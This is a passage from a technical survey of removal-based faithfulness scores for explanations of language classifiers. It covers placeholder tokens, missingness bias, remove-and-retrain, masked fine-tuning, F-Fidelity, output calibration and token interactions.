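where $\bar{f}_{\text{other}}$ is the average output over all other candidates, weighted by likelihood. Suppose a review says "two thumbs up" and the language model gives "up" a probability of 0.95. Even if every other word took the positive probability from 99 per cent to zero, "up" would get an attribution of only about five points. Synonyms cause a similar problem. If the language model replaces "great" with "wonderful", the token has gone but the praise hasn't.

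Kim and colleagues' results may contain an example. When they trained BERT further on film reviews before using it to fill gaps, the attribution of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They counted this as an improvement because neither word should affect the sentiment. But the extra training also makes both words easier for BERT to predict, which would shrink their attributions even if the classifier relied on them. *Double Trouble* (2021) criticizes the use of masked language models to generate substitutes.

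Harbecke and Alt have a possible reply. They interpret a word's attribution as the value of the information it adds, and a word that is predictable from its context adds almost none. This is coherent, but it doesn't measure which words the classifier uses. In "thumbs up", a classifier could respond to "up" and ignore "thumbs", even though "thumbs" makes "up" predictable.

Substitutes also get worse as more tokens are removed. Kim and colleagues stopped their removal test at 20 per cent of the tokens because BERT was trained to fill gaps in texts that were mostly intact. Once most of a review has been removed, the sampled words amount to a new review, whose sentiment may differ from the original's.

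### How far masked texts are from real ones

*Faithful to Whom?*, the first version of a study by Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), measured how unusual a classifier's internal representations of masked texts are. They averaged each text's token vectors in the second-last layer to get one vector of 768 numbers per text, then averaged these over a dataset to get a centroid, the typical position of a real text. Next, they replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, most important first, and measured the cosine similarity between the new vectors and the centroid. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

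The centroid had shifted by the following amounts when the number of masked tokens reached about half the average text length:

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| WikiToxic (Wikipedia comments) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Climate change (tweets) | 0.46 | 0.34 |

If the similarity starts at 1, a shift of 0.40 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees and a shift of 0.15 to 32 degrees. The texts also became more alike as the same token made up more of each one.

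Each removal affects a short text much more than a long one. The SST-2 texts averaged 12 tokens and the WikiToxic texts 97. When Crothers and colleagues projected the vectors onto two dimensions, masking two tokens moved the SST-2 texts far outside the region of real texts, while the WikiToxic texts moved relatively little. But measuring fidelity usually requires masking far more than two tokens in a long text. On WikiToxic, BERT changed its prediction only after an average of about 70 per cent of the tokens had been masked, or about 68 of 97.

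In these measurements, classifiers represent masked texts differently from the texts they were trained on. Crothers and colleagues infer that this difference may cause the predicted class to change, and they suggest that RoBERTa's smaller shift on WikiToxic may explain why its predictions there rarely changed. They didn't test either claim directly. Some of the shift is automatic, because the average includes the vectors at the masked positions. The classification layer reads the start marker's vector instead of this average, and that vector may have moved less.

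Distance and behaviour are only loosely related in their data. The three largest shifts in the table occur with the three lowest shares of texts that never changed class. However, a shift of 0.15 occurs both for BERT on SST-2, where 35 per cent of texts never changed class, and for RoBERTa on Civil Comments, where 94 per cent never did. The datasets also differ in their tasks, so isolating the effect of distance would require comparing texts that had lost similar information but moved by different distances.

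### Missingness bias

An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily a problem if the classifier still handles it sensibly. But the classifier may show *missingness bias*, a systematic shift in predictions caused by the removal itself rather than the lost information. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from medical imaging. A classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

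To measure the bias, they use a formula from earlier work on images:

$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{\text{KL}}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}'}\,\text{Class}(f(x'))\;\Big\|\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\text{Class}(f(x))\Bigr)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ contains intact texts, and $\mathcal{D}'$ contains texts from which each token has been removed with a fixed probability. $\text{Class}$ turns a prediction into a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class, so each average lists the share of texts assigned to each class. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one such list differs from another. If class $c$ has share $P_c$ in $\mathcal{D}'$ and $Q_c$ in $\mathcal{D}$, the divergence is $\sum_c P_c \ln(P_c/Q_c)$.

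Suppose a sentiment classifier labels half of the intact reviews positive, but 80 per cent of them once half the tokens are missing. The bias is then

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

It would be zero if the shares stayed equal, and 0.69 if every damaged review came out positive.

The formula does not detect changes that cancel out. If half the predictions were positive and removal reversed every prediction, the shares would stay at one half and the measured bias would be zero. The formula also counts changes that removal should cause as bias. If 10 per cent of comments were toxic, each because of one insult, and removing words at random took out half of the insults, a perfect classifier would call 5 per cent of the comments toxic, and the formula would give it a bias of 0.017. A non-zero value is therefore clear evidence of missingness bias only where losing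 the information should not have changed the class shares.

Sridhar and colleagues report that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing, so AOPC combines outputs with different amounts of bias. They also found that a built-in way of handling missing input can make the bias worse. On tabular breast cancer data, a decision-tree model had a bias of 0.102 when average values replaced the missing ones and 0.213 with its built-in method. They regard blocked attention in a language model as the same type of remedy, which is a reason to test it before trusting it, although a result on tabular data may not carry over to text.

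### Omitted text in generative models

Removing words from a chatbot-style model's input often requires inventing a placeholder. Sridhar and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a generative model from Meta, questions from medical exams and replaced some of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". The tokenizer probably splits this string into several tokens, which would shift the positions of later ones even though the number of words stays the same. The researchers also tried dropping tokens and blocking attention. Across images, text and tables, changing the replacement had inconsistent effects on the bias.

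*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether generative models notice deletions. Fourteen models received a document and a copy missing about a tenth of its elements, such as lines of a poem, and had to list what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, where F1 penalises both missed items and false alarms. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines into poems instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored close to 99.5.

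Marking each gap with the words "missing line" helped a great deal:

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |

A row of ten underscores also helped, though less. Fu and colleagues suggest that self-attention struggles with deletions because there is no token at the gap to attend to. Their result fits this hypothesis but doesn't establish it, since a marker also shows how many gaps there are and where, which would make the task easier for any reader.

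The task is not classification, and the models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better. Still, the results are useful for removal scores because they show that deletion and a placeholder can be very different inputs to a generative model. After a deletion, the model may treat the remaining text as complete. Deletion could therefore be closer to a pure loss of information than a placeholder, which marks the gap and may itself affect the answer.

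### Confident answers from one or two words

Researchers worried about damaged text even before BERT. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted the *least* important word from an input, recalculated the importance of the rest, and repeated this while the prediction stayed the same. If the importance values were right, the last few words should have been the ones the model relied on. AOPC and comprehensiveness remove the most important words first, so sufficiency, which keeps those words, is the closest equivalent.

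Feng and colleagues mainly studied three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the hypothesis. On average, the models kept their predictions with 2.3 words left on SQuAD and VQA, and 1.5 on SNLI. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

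Shortening the questions lowered people's scores from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA. On SNLI, their accuracy fell from 76.4 to 27.7 per cent where the hypothesis followed from the premise and from 76.2 to 60.6 per cent for contradictions, but hardly changed for neutral pairs. Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose between these shortened texts and texts of equal length with words deleted at random. People preferred the non-random version between 42 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on the task, which is not far from chance.

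These cases are extreme by design, because Feng and colleagues searched over several deletions at each step to find the shortest text that kept the prediction, whereas a removal score uses whatever text the ranking produces. Their models also predate the Transformer classifiers in later studies. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied the same procedure to BERT-based models that judge the sentiment towards a particular target, and found that most of the shortened texts it discusses could be interpreted meaningfully. However, it never deleted the words naming the target, which probably helped.

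Feng and colleagues attribute the confident answers to the fact that models are never trained on inputs with no right answer. They got similar results from earlier stages of training, so training for too long doesn't seem to be the cause. Further training on the shortened texts partly fixed the problem. Kim and colleagues had blamed unfamiliar input for *lowering* confidence. Both effects seem to occur, so a removal score can't be corrected by assuming that damaging the input always changes confidence in the same direction.

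Feng and colleagues gave fifty shortened SNLI hypotheses from each class to a second model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction 81.3 per cent of the time. Unrelated guesses among three equally common classes would agree about a third of the time, so the confident answers weren't arbitrary. The remaining words probably carried statistical patterns that both models had learned from the same data. Earlier work had found that SNLI hypotheses contain enough such patterns to train a classifier without the premises.

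### Whether nonsense is a fair test

Some of the disagreement about placeholders is about what an explanation should describe. One view is that a classifier is a function on every possible sequence of tokens, so its behaviour on any of them is fair evidence. For example, a network's response to a one-word question is still a fact about the network, even though the question is nonsense to people. Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms fit this view. One of them requires two networks with identical outputs on all inputs to receive identical attributions, regardless of which inputs are likely to occur.

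Feng and colleagues partly support this view with the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The accompanying paragraph describes two teams, so a person needs the word "Broncos" to answer. The model ranked "Broncos" as the least important word and still answered correctly without it. An explanation that leaves out the word looks wrong, but Feng and colleagues blame the model, not the explanation method.

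Unrealistic text can also separate tokens that always appear together in realistic text. If "San" and "Francisco" always appear together in real reviews, the only way to tell which one a classifier responds to is to remove one and keep the other.

Harbecke and Alt take the opposite view, arguing that researchers should analyse language classifiers only on inputs that could actually occur, since outputs elsewhere need not have anything to do with the classifier's decisions. Their example of a classifier that penalises bad grammar is harmless. Sridhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which someone exploits a model's response to damaged inputs to hide its use of race or gender. A model could discriminate on every real application but switch to a harmless rule whenever words are missing. Its removal scores would correctly describe the function it computes but misrepresent every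 decision it made about a real person.

I think this example shows why being a fact about the network isn't enough.

The right test depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer who wants to know how a classifier will treat truncated or garbled messages can test it on damaged text without further assumptions. To explain why the classifier labelled an intact review positive, however, the developer needs evidence that it processes the damaged version in much the same way. Sampling realistic substitutes for the removed tokens reduces the need for this evidence but doesn't eliminate it, because, as Harbecke and Alt concede, even good language models sometimes produce text that is ungrammatical or makes no sense for the task.

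## Training or calibrating the classifier for missing tokens

Researchers have also adapted classifiers to damaged text, rather than making the text look normal to them. They have done this by training classifiers on inputs with missing parts or by correcting their outputs afterwards. With either method, the resulting score may describe the changed classifier better than it describes the original.

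### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure for images called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In every image, replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels, say 30 per cent, with the average colour.
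3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after replacing the same share of randomly chosen pixels.

Removing the tokens that a good attribution ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing random tokens does. ROAR measures accuracy over a whole test set, whereas AOPC and comprehensiveness measure how much the probability of one class changes on each text.

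The main argument for retraining comes from experiments that remove pixels at random. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an ordinary network was 76.7 per cent accurate. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. The altered images still contained most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

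They also built an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 input numbers carried information, and used the worst possible ranking, which removed the 12 useless numbers first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative numbers.

Under ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking on three image datasets. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of an attribution did far better. The study required training five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, or 2,700 training runs.

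Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) more cautiously describes ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the *dataset*.

The difference matters when a text contains several clues. Suppose every positive review contains both the word "great" and the rating "10/10", and the classifier only uses "great". A correct attribution ranks "great" first and some irrelevant word second. If both are removed, a new network can still learn to use the rating, so accuracy stays high. An incorrect attribution ranks "great" first and the rating second. Removing those leaves the new network with neither clue, so accuracy falls and ROAR would score the incorrect attribution higher.

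### The recursive version for text

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts ROAR to text, using the mask token so that each text keeps its length. It illustrates the redundancy problem with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" changes little, because a retrained network can rely on "liked". But the original classifier may have ignored "liked", in which case a faithful attribution would not rank it highly.

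Recursive ROAR masks the top 10 per cent of tokens, retrains the network, and computes new attributions from it before masking the next 10 per cent. Once "great" is masked, a faithful attribution should rank "liked" near the top. On the artificial data from Hooker and colleagues, the recursive version with a linear model's weights as the attribution matched the ideal removal order, while ordinary ROAR did not. On a set of long medical records used to detect diabetes, removing tokens by gradient beat random removal only with the recursive version.

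Madsen and colleagues summarise the result in one number. Let $p(r)$ be the network's performance after masking a share $r$ of the tokens by attribution, and $b(r)$ its performance after masking the same share at random. Their score is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl[b(r)-p(r)\bigr]\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl[b(r)-b(1)\bigr]\,dr}$$

A random ranking scores 0, and a ranking that immediately lowers performance to the level of a fully masked text scores 1, or 100 per cent. Some of the results, given in per cent, compare RoBERTa with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text token by token. The bAbI-3 task is to answer questions about short artificial stories.

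| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Neither method is consistently better, even though integrated gradients take about fifty times as much computation. On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random for the LSTM but had the higher score for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method for all classifiers. Some of the figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the −27.9, for example, runs from about −77 to −10.

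The step size also matters. On bAbI-3, masking the top 10 per cent of tokens at once, about 30 tokens, lowered RoBERTa's performance to 65 per cent. Masking 10 tokens one at a time, with retraining and re-ranking after each, lowered it to 30 per cent. Masking 10 per cent at a time therefore leaves many redundant words in place, but smaller steps require far more training.

Recursion also moves the score further from the original classifier. The ranking used to raise the masked share from 40 to 50 per cent comes from the fourth retrained network, and the original classifier influences it only through the tokens already masked. Madsen and colleagues accept that they evaluate an architecture rather than a particular trained model. That may be enough for choosing an attribution method for RoBERTa in general, but it can't verify an explanation of a prediction by a classifier already in use.

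### How masks reveal the class

Retraining creates a further problem because the new network can learn from the masks themselves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained network extra clues. The same can happen with text. If an attribution usually picks the last word of a positive review and the first word of a negative one, the new network can tell the class from the mask's position alone. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, credit Rong and colleagues with showing that such patterns can contain enough class information to affect the evaluation.

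The words that remain can reveal the class too. Madsen and colleagues imagine that "and" is somewhat more common in positive reviews, and that the attribution marks it as important only in those reviews. Masking then removes it from every positive review, so any review that still contains "and" must be negative. This effect may explain why RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly when the masked share reached 60 per cent.

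They blame this on computing attributions for the correct class, which they do so that an attribution's score won't depend on the classifier's accuracy. Switching to the predicted class, as Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer, probably wouldn't help much, because an accurate classifier usually predicts the correct class. Recursion helps somewhat, since the next attribution may mark "and" as important in negative reviews, so it gets removed there too.

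According to Madsen and colleagues, this leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more. It can still distort a comparison, because if two attributions are equally faithful, the one whose masks reveal more about the class will get the lower score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another persistent bias in ROAR, related to how blurry an attribution is. In text, the closest equivalent of a blurry attribution would be one that gives neighbouring tokens similar scores.

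### Training on randomly masked texts

Both kinds of leakage depend on using the attribution to choose which tokens to remove from the training texts. Random masking avoids this, and it requires only one round of training, however many attributions are tested. Hase, Xie and Bansal trained a model this way in 2021 to handle a fixed number of masked tokens. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extended the approach to any number.

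BERT-type models are pretrained on text with about 12 or 15 per cent of the tokens masked, while computing a removal score may require masking anything from none to all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples uses no masks, so the model may lose what it learned about them. In *masked fine-tuning*, half of each batch of training texts stays intact. For each text in the other half, the procedure draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masks that share of the tokens at random. The model has to predict the correct label for texts in both halves.

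Madsen and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on intact texts. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two of the bAbI tasks, the larger version of RoBERTa failed to train properly in up to three of five runs.

Only the length of a fully masked text is left, so a classifier should do at least as well on such texts as one that always predicts the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning but reached this level after masked fine-tuning. This matters for removal scores because, after masked fine-tuning, the last part of the curve reflects a sensible default instead of an arbitrary reaction to mask tokens.

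No such level of accuracy is known for partly masked texts, so Madsen and colleagues used MaSF, a statistical test originally developed for images. It first records how the values inside the network are distributed over validation texts prepared in the same way as the training texts. For each new masked text, it then calculates how unusual each internal value is and combines the results into a single p-value. Finally, it combines the p-values of all test texts. A result below 0.05 counts as evidence that at least some of the texts are out of distribution.

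Madsen and colleagues ran the test separately for each attribution method, because masking the most important tokens produces different texts from masking at random. Only masked fine-tuning passed consistently. A few datasets failed at 100 per cent masking, which they attribute to the small number of nearly empty texts among the validation examples.

Passing the test means only that the test found no evidence that the inputs were unfamiliar to the classifier. The test also doesn't measure whether the classifier uses the remaining words as it would in the intact text. Even if both "great" and a masked gap are entirely familiar to the classifier, it could still switch to a different clue whenever the gap appears.

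To measure faithfulness, Madsen and colleagues mask the top-ranked tokens in steps and recompute the attribution after each step, as in Recursive ROAR, but they use the same network throughout. On SST-2, gradients scored 40 per cent, compared with 26 per cent under Recursive ROAR, and integrated gradients without signs scored 45 per cent, compared with 33. They call the comparison imperfect because the networks differ and retraining leaks the label.

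Occlusion with signs, which distinguishes words that support a class from words that count against it, scored 171 per cent. A score can exceed 100 because removing only the words that support the right answer can push the network towards the wrong one, which lowers accuracy below that of a fully masked text. A search for the masking order that lowers performance most scored highest, at 187 per cent. This was expected, because the search optimises the quantity that the score measures. Occlusion has a similar advantage, since it ranks tokens by the effect of masking each one and the score measures the effect of masking several. These results are therefore weak evidence that occlusion explains the classifier better in any broader sense.

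We learn little from masked fine-tuning about a classifier trained without masks. Madsen and colleagues propose deploying the masked fine-tuned version, so that the measured model and the deployed model are the same. This is a good solution for a developer who can still choose how to train. But the training may also change which words the classifier depends on. If "beautiful" is often missing during training, the classifier may learn to use "solemn" as well. Removing "beautiful" would then have less effect than it had on the original classifier, and that smaller effect would be an accurate measurement of the new one.

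### Removing fewer tokens from a fine-tuned copy

The *F-Fidelity* method also fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on random masks, but with much lighter masking, by default at most 10 per cent of the input. Its scores then stay within that limit. (Zheng and colleagues use "fidelity" for a fall in accuracy, not for the number of tokens one must remove to change the class.)

Suppose an explanation marks 40 tokens as important in a 100-token review. Removing all 40 would produce a text unlike any in the fine-tuning data. F-Fidelity would normally remove a random half of them, which is 20, but the limit reduces this to 10. It draws 10 of the 40 at random, runs the fine-tuned copy, repeats this 50 times, and averages the results. In general, if a text has $n$ tokens and the explanation marks $s$ of them, the share of the marked tokens to remove is

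$$\alpha = \min\!\left(\alpha_0,\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the intended share (0.5) and $\beta$ is the limit used in fine-tuning (0.1). A second score removes unmarked tokens in the same way and should barely change accuracy if the explanation is good.

This design can also help find how many tokens matter. Zheng and colleagues prove that the expected score peaks at the size of the most influential group when tokens fall into groups of equal influence and the attribution ranks them correctly. For example, if 30 of the 100 tokens form that group, the expected score doesn't fall until the explanation includes all 30. After that it doesn't rise, because the ten random removals increasingly hit less important tokens. But the proof assumes that tokens within a group are interchangeable, which words in a sentence seldom are.

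To test their score, Zheng and colleagues created explanations with a known order of quality. They replaced increasing amounts of a reasonable attribution with noise, usually in steps of 20 per cent, which gave six versions from intact to fully random. A good score should rank them in that order. The correlations below compare the known order with the overall ranking when important features are removed. A perfect result is −1, because more noise should mean a smaller fall in accuracy.

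| Classifier and data | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 images (SmoothGrad-Squared) | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 images (GradCAM) | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | −1.00 | not run | −1.00 |
| Transformer, SST-2 | −0.94 | not run | −1.00 |
| LSTM and Transformer, BoolQ questions | −1.00 | not run | −1.00 |

The names in brackets are the image attribution methods to which noise was added. ROAR ranked the versions of GradCAM in almost exactly the wrong order. But on text, plain removal did nearly as well as F-Fidelity, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler scores for language classifiers that tolerate missing words.

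They attribute the difference to robustness. Removing 10 per cent of the input lowered the image network's accuracy from 73.2 to 41.8 per cent, but the LSTM's accuracy on SST-2 only from 82.5 to 79.8 per cent. The Transformer's accuracy fell more than the LSTM's, from 80.9 to 73.3 per cent, but fine-tuning reduced this drop to about two points. Both text classifiers were small, and their accuracy of just over 80 per cent was well below RoBERTa's, so the results may not hold for the pretrained models used in most studies of removal scores.

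The text results still support using removal scores to compare explanations of one classifier, but they don't show that the scores can compare two classifiers. The test is also fairly easy, since real attribution methods may differ by much less than a 20 per cent step in noise.

The fine-tuned copy is meant only for evaluation, so it should behave like the original. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this. The original Transformer and its copy classified 80.85 and 80.73 per cent of intact SST-2 sentences correctly, but they could still disagree on up to 38 per cent if they made their mistakes on different sentences. Zheng and colleagues tested agreement directly only on images, where copies trained with heavier masking agreed less with the original. Light masking is therefore a compromise between handling missing tokens and staying close to the original.

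### Correcting the outputs of a frozen classifier

Sridhar and colleagues, who measured missingness bias as a shift in the predicted classes, question whether the network needs retraining at all. Their method, MCal, leaves all its parameters unchanged and applies a correction to its raw scores. If $z(x')$ contains the raw scores for a damaged text, the corrected scores are

$$R(z) = Wz(x') + b$$

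The matrix $W$ can stretch and mix the scores of the different classes, and the vector $b$ can raise or lower them. For a question with four possible answers, this requires only 20 numbers. To find them, MCal pairs each intact text $x$ with a damaged copy $x'$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Bigl[-\log \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(Wz(x')+b\bigr)_{\hat c(x)}\Bigr]$$

where $\hat c(x)$ is the class that the original model predicts for the intact text. No correct labels are needed. The loss is small when the corrected output on the damaged text gives that class a high probability.

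The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one, as it can for a whole network. In Sridhar and colleagues' experiments with different amounts of training data, each run took at most five seconds. Convexity guarantees only the best correction of this form for the chosen target, not that the target is right.

Because the bias changes with the share of tokens removed, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each removal rate, such as 10 or 20 per cent, and using the closest one for each input. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Separate corrections complicate removal scores, though, because the correction changes as an evaluator removes more tokens. A sudden drop in the curve may then come from switching corrections rather than from losing a word.

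For language, Sridhar and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Fine-tuning the model on damaged questions left a missingness bias of 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA. On MedQA, separate corrections reduced the bias more than a single correction did, and neither approach harmed accuracy. They report that MCal often left less bias than retraining across images, text and tables.

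Less bias doesn't necessarily mean better explanations. The main evidence on explanation quality comes from brain scans, where LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores after a single correction for all removal rates. The only evidence for language is a small case study with GPT-4o-mini. On one exam question about a drug's side effects, the correction made LIME give more weight to "hematuria", a telling symptom, and less to "suprapubic", which only describes a location. This makes the explanation more plausible to a doctor, but it isn't evidence that the model relied on "hematuria". Sridhar and colleagues themselves call for expert validation and further tests of faithfulness.

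### Whether the correction hides real losses

One objection to MCal is that it trains its correction to reproduce the original prediction even when the words behind that prediction are gone. If the correction succeeded completely, removing those words would have no effect, and every removal score would be useless.

A simple example shows why this need not happen. Suppose a classifier labels half of all intact reviews positive, and that missing words raise its positive score by two points relative to its negative score. After the damage, some reviews still contain praise, some still contain criticism, and some contain neither:

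| What is left | Gap between raw scores | Positive probability before correction | Share originally labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 5 | 99% | 95% |
| Neither | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Criticism | −1 | 27% | 5% |

The best correction subtracts about two from every gap, which gives positive probabilities close to 95, 50 and 5 per cent. A review that has lost its decisive words gets 50 per cent, although the training target was always its original class. MCal's only input is the raw scores, and these aren't enough to tell which of the "neither" reviews were originally positive. Its best prediction is therefore the proportion of such reviews that were positive. This is close to what Lundberg and Lee wanted for a text with missing tokens, which was the model's expected output given the tokens that are present.

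The objection is stronger when the remaining words contain a weak trace of the original class. Suppose the praise has gone, but the review still mentions an actor who appears mostly in good films. The original classifier hardly uses the name, so the gap is only 0.2 and the positive probability is 55 per cent. If 95 per cent of damaged reviews with this gap were originally positive, the loss on them is lowest when the gap is multiplied by about 15, which raises the probability to 95 per cent. Removing the praise then seems to lower the probability by only a few points instead of more than forty, and the actor's name looks almost sufficient. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that such traces are common, since a second model usually made the same predictions from the few words they left.

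The same objection applies to masked fine-tuning and F-Fidelity, perhaps more strongly. They also train on examples where the tokens supporting the answer may be missing, and they can change the whole network, so it can learn to use clues that the original classifier never used. MCal can only amplify or combine differences already present in the original classifier's raw scores.

The brain-scan results don't settle how serious the problem is. The correction improved sufficiency, but it also reduced the fall in probability when the top-ranked parts of the scan were removed. Sridhar and colleagues call this fall sensitivity and count the reduction as greater robustness, whereas DeYoung and colleagues call it comprehensiveness and consider a larger fall better. The correction could have both effects simply by making the model keep its original answer more often, whichever parts are missing.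 Scoring a random ranking with the same correction would help to show whether this happened or the explanations got better. If the random ranking's sufficiency improved as much as LIME's, the gain would have nothing to do with the ranking.

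## Tokens whose effects depend on one another

Removal scores can be misleading even when a classifier handles missing tokens perfectly, because a token's effect often depends on which other tokens are present.

In "a funny, charming film", the two adjectives are redundant, since either is enough to show approval. In a conjunction, by contrast, both tokens are needed. "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is running" only when both "asleep" and "running" are present. Multiword expressions often work the same way, as in "the ending falls flat", which is criticism although neither "falls" nor "flat" is critical on its own. Pieces of a single word can also depend on one another. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", removing "un" leaves a word that means nearly the opposite.

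*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) illustrates negation with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the classifier's score from positive to negative. Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive attributions. These separate scores don't show that "fails" contributes positively only because "never" comes before it.

Each of these cases involves an *interaction*, which is the difference between the tokens' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects.

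### Either token or both tokens

Suppose a text has two tokens and a classifier's output is either 1 or 0. Under an OR rule, the output is 1 if at least one token is present, as with "funny" and "charming". Under an AND rule, it is 1 only if both are present, as with "falls" and "flat". If $f(1,0)$ is the output when only the first token is present, and so on, the interaction between the two is

$$I_{12} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

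The two rules compare as follows:

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion attributions | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Fall in output after one removal, then two | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| Average fall over the two removals | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fidelity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sufficiency of one token (lower is better) | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

If a classifier outputs 1 when either of two tokens is present (OR), the first token added gets all the Shapley credit. If it outputs 1 only when both are present (AND), the second token added does. Averaging over the two orders gives each token 0.5 in both cases, even though removing one token from the full input leaves the output unchanged under OR and drops it to 0 under AND.

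Both attributions are correct Shapley values, and no other ranking would score better because the tokens are interchangeable. Yet the average fall is twice as large under AND. Sufficiency is better under OR, because either token alone is enough to produce the prediction. These differences come entirely from how the classifier combines its tokens.

The sign of an interaction depends on whether tokens are added or removed. The formula adds tokens to an empty text. Redundancy is therefore negative, since two redundant tokens add less together than the sum of their separate effects. The sign reverses when tokens are removed from the full text, because removing both redundant tokens does more damage than the two single removals combined.

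Edin and colleagues point out that the OR rule makes some tests of attributions impossible to pass. One test, sensitivity-n, requires the attributions of any removed tokens to add up to the change in output. Under OR, removing either token alone changes nothing, so both attributions must be 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so they must also add up to 1. AND leads to a similar contradiction, because removing either token or both changes the output by 1, so each attribution must be 1 and their sum must also be 1.

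Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure has the same problem, even though it penalises squared error instead of requiring an exact match. If the three possible removals are equally likely, the best attributions are 1/3 each under OR and 2/3 each under AND, and both leave an average squared error of 1/9. An evaluator who didn't know this might blame the explanation method for an error that no pair of attributions could avoid.

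It is harder to say how much this matters in real classifiers. Edin and colleagues searched for the removal orders that lower a classifier's output most and least, keeping only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough on most of their datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news texts, required 1,000. They speculate, but didn't test, that some words in AG-News only have an effect when removed together, so a narrow search would discard the right order before the effect shows.

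### What the impossibility theorems prove

If OR and AND can share the same attributions, one may wonder what an attribution tells its user at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer from a feature's attribution how the model would respond to changes in that feature near its current value. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

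- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
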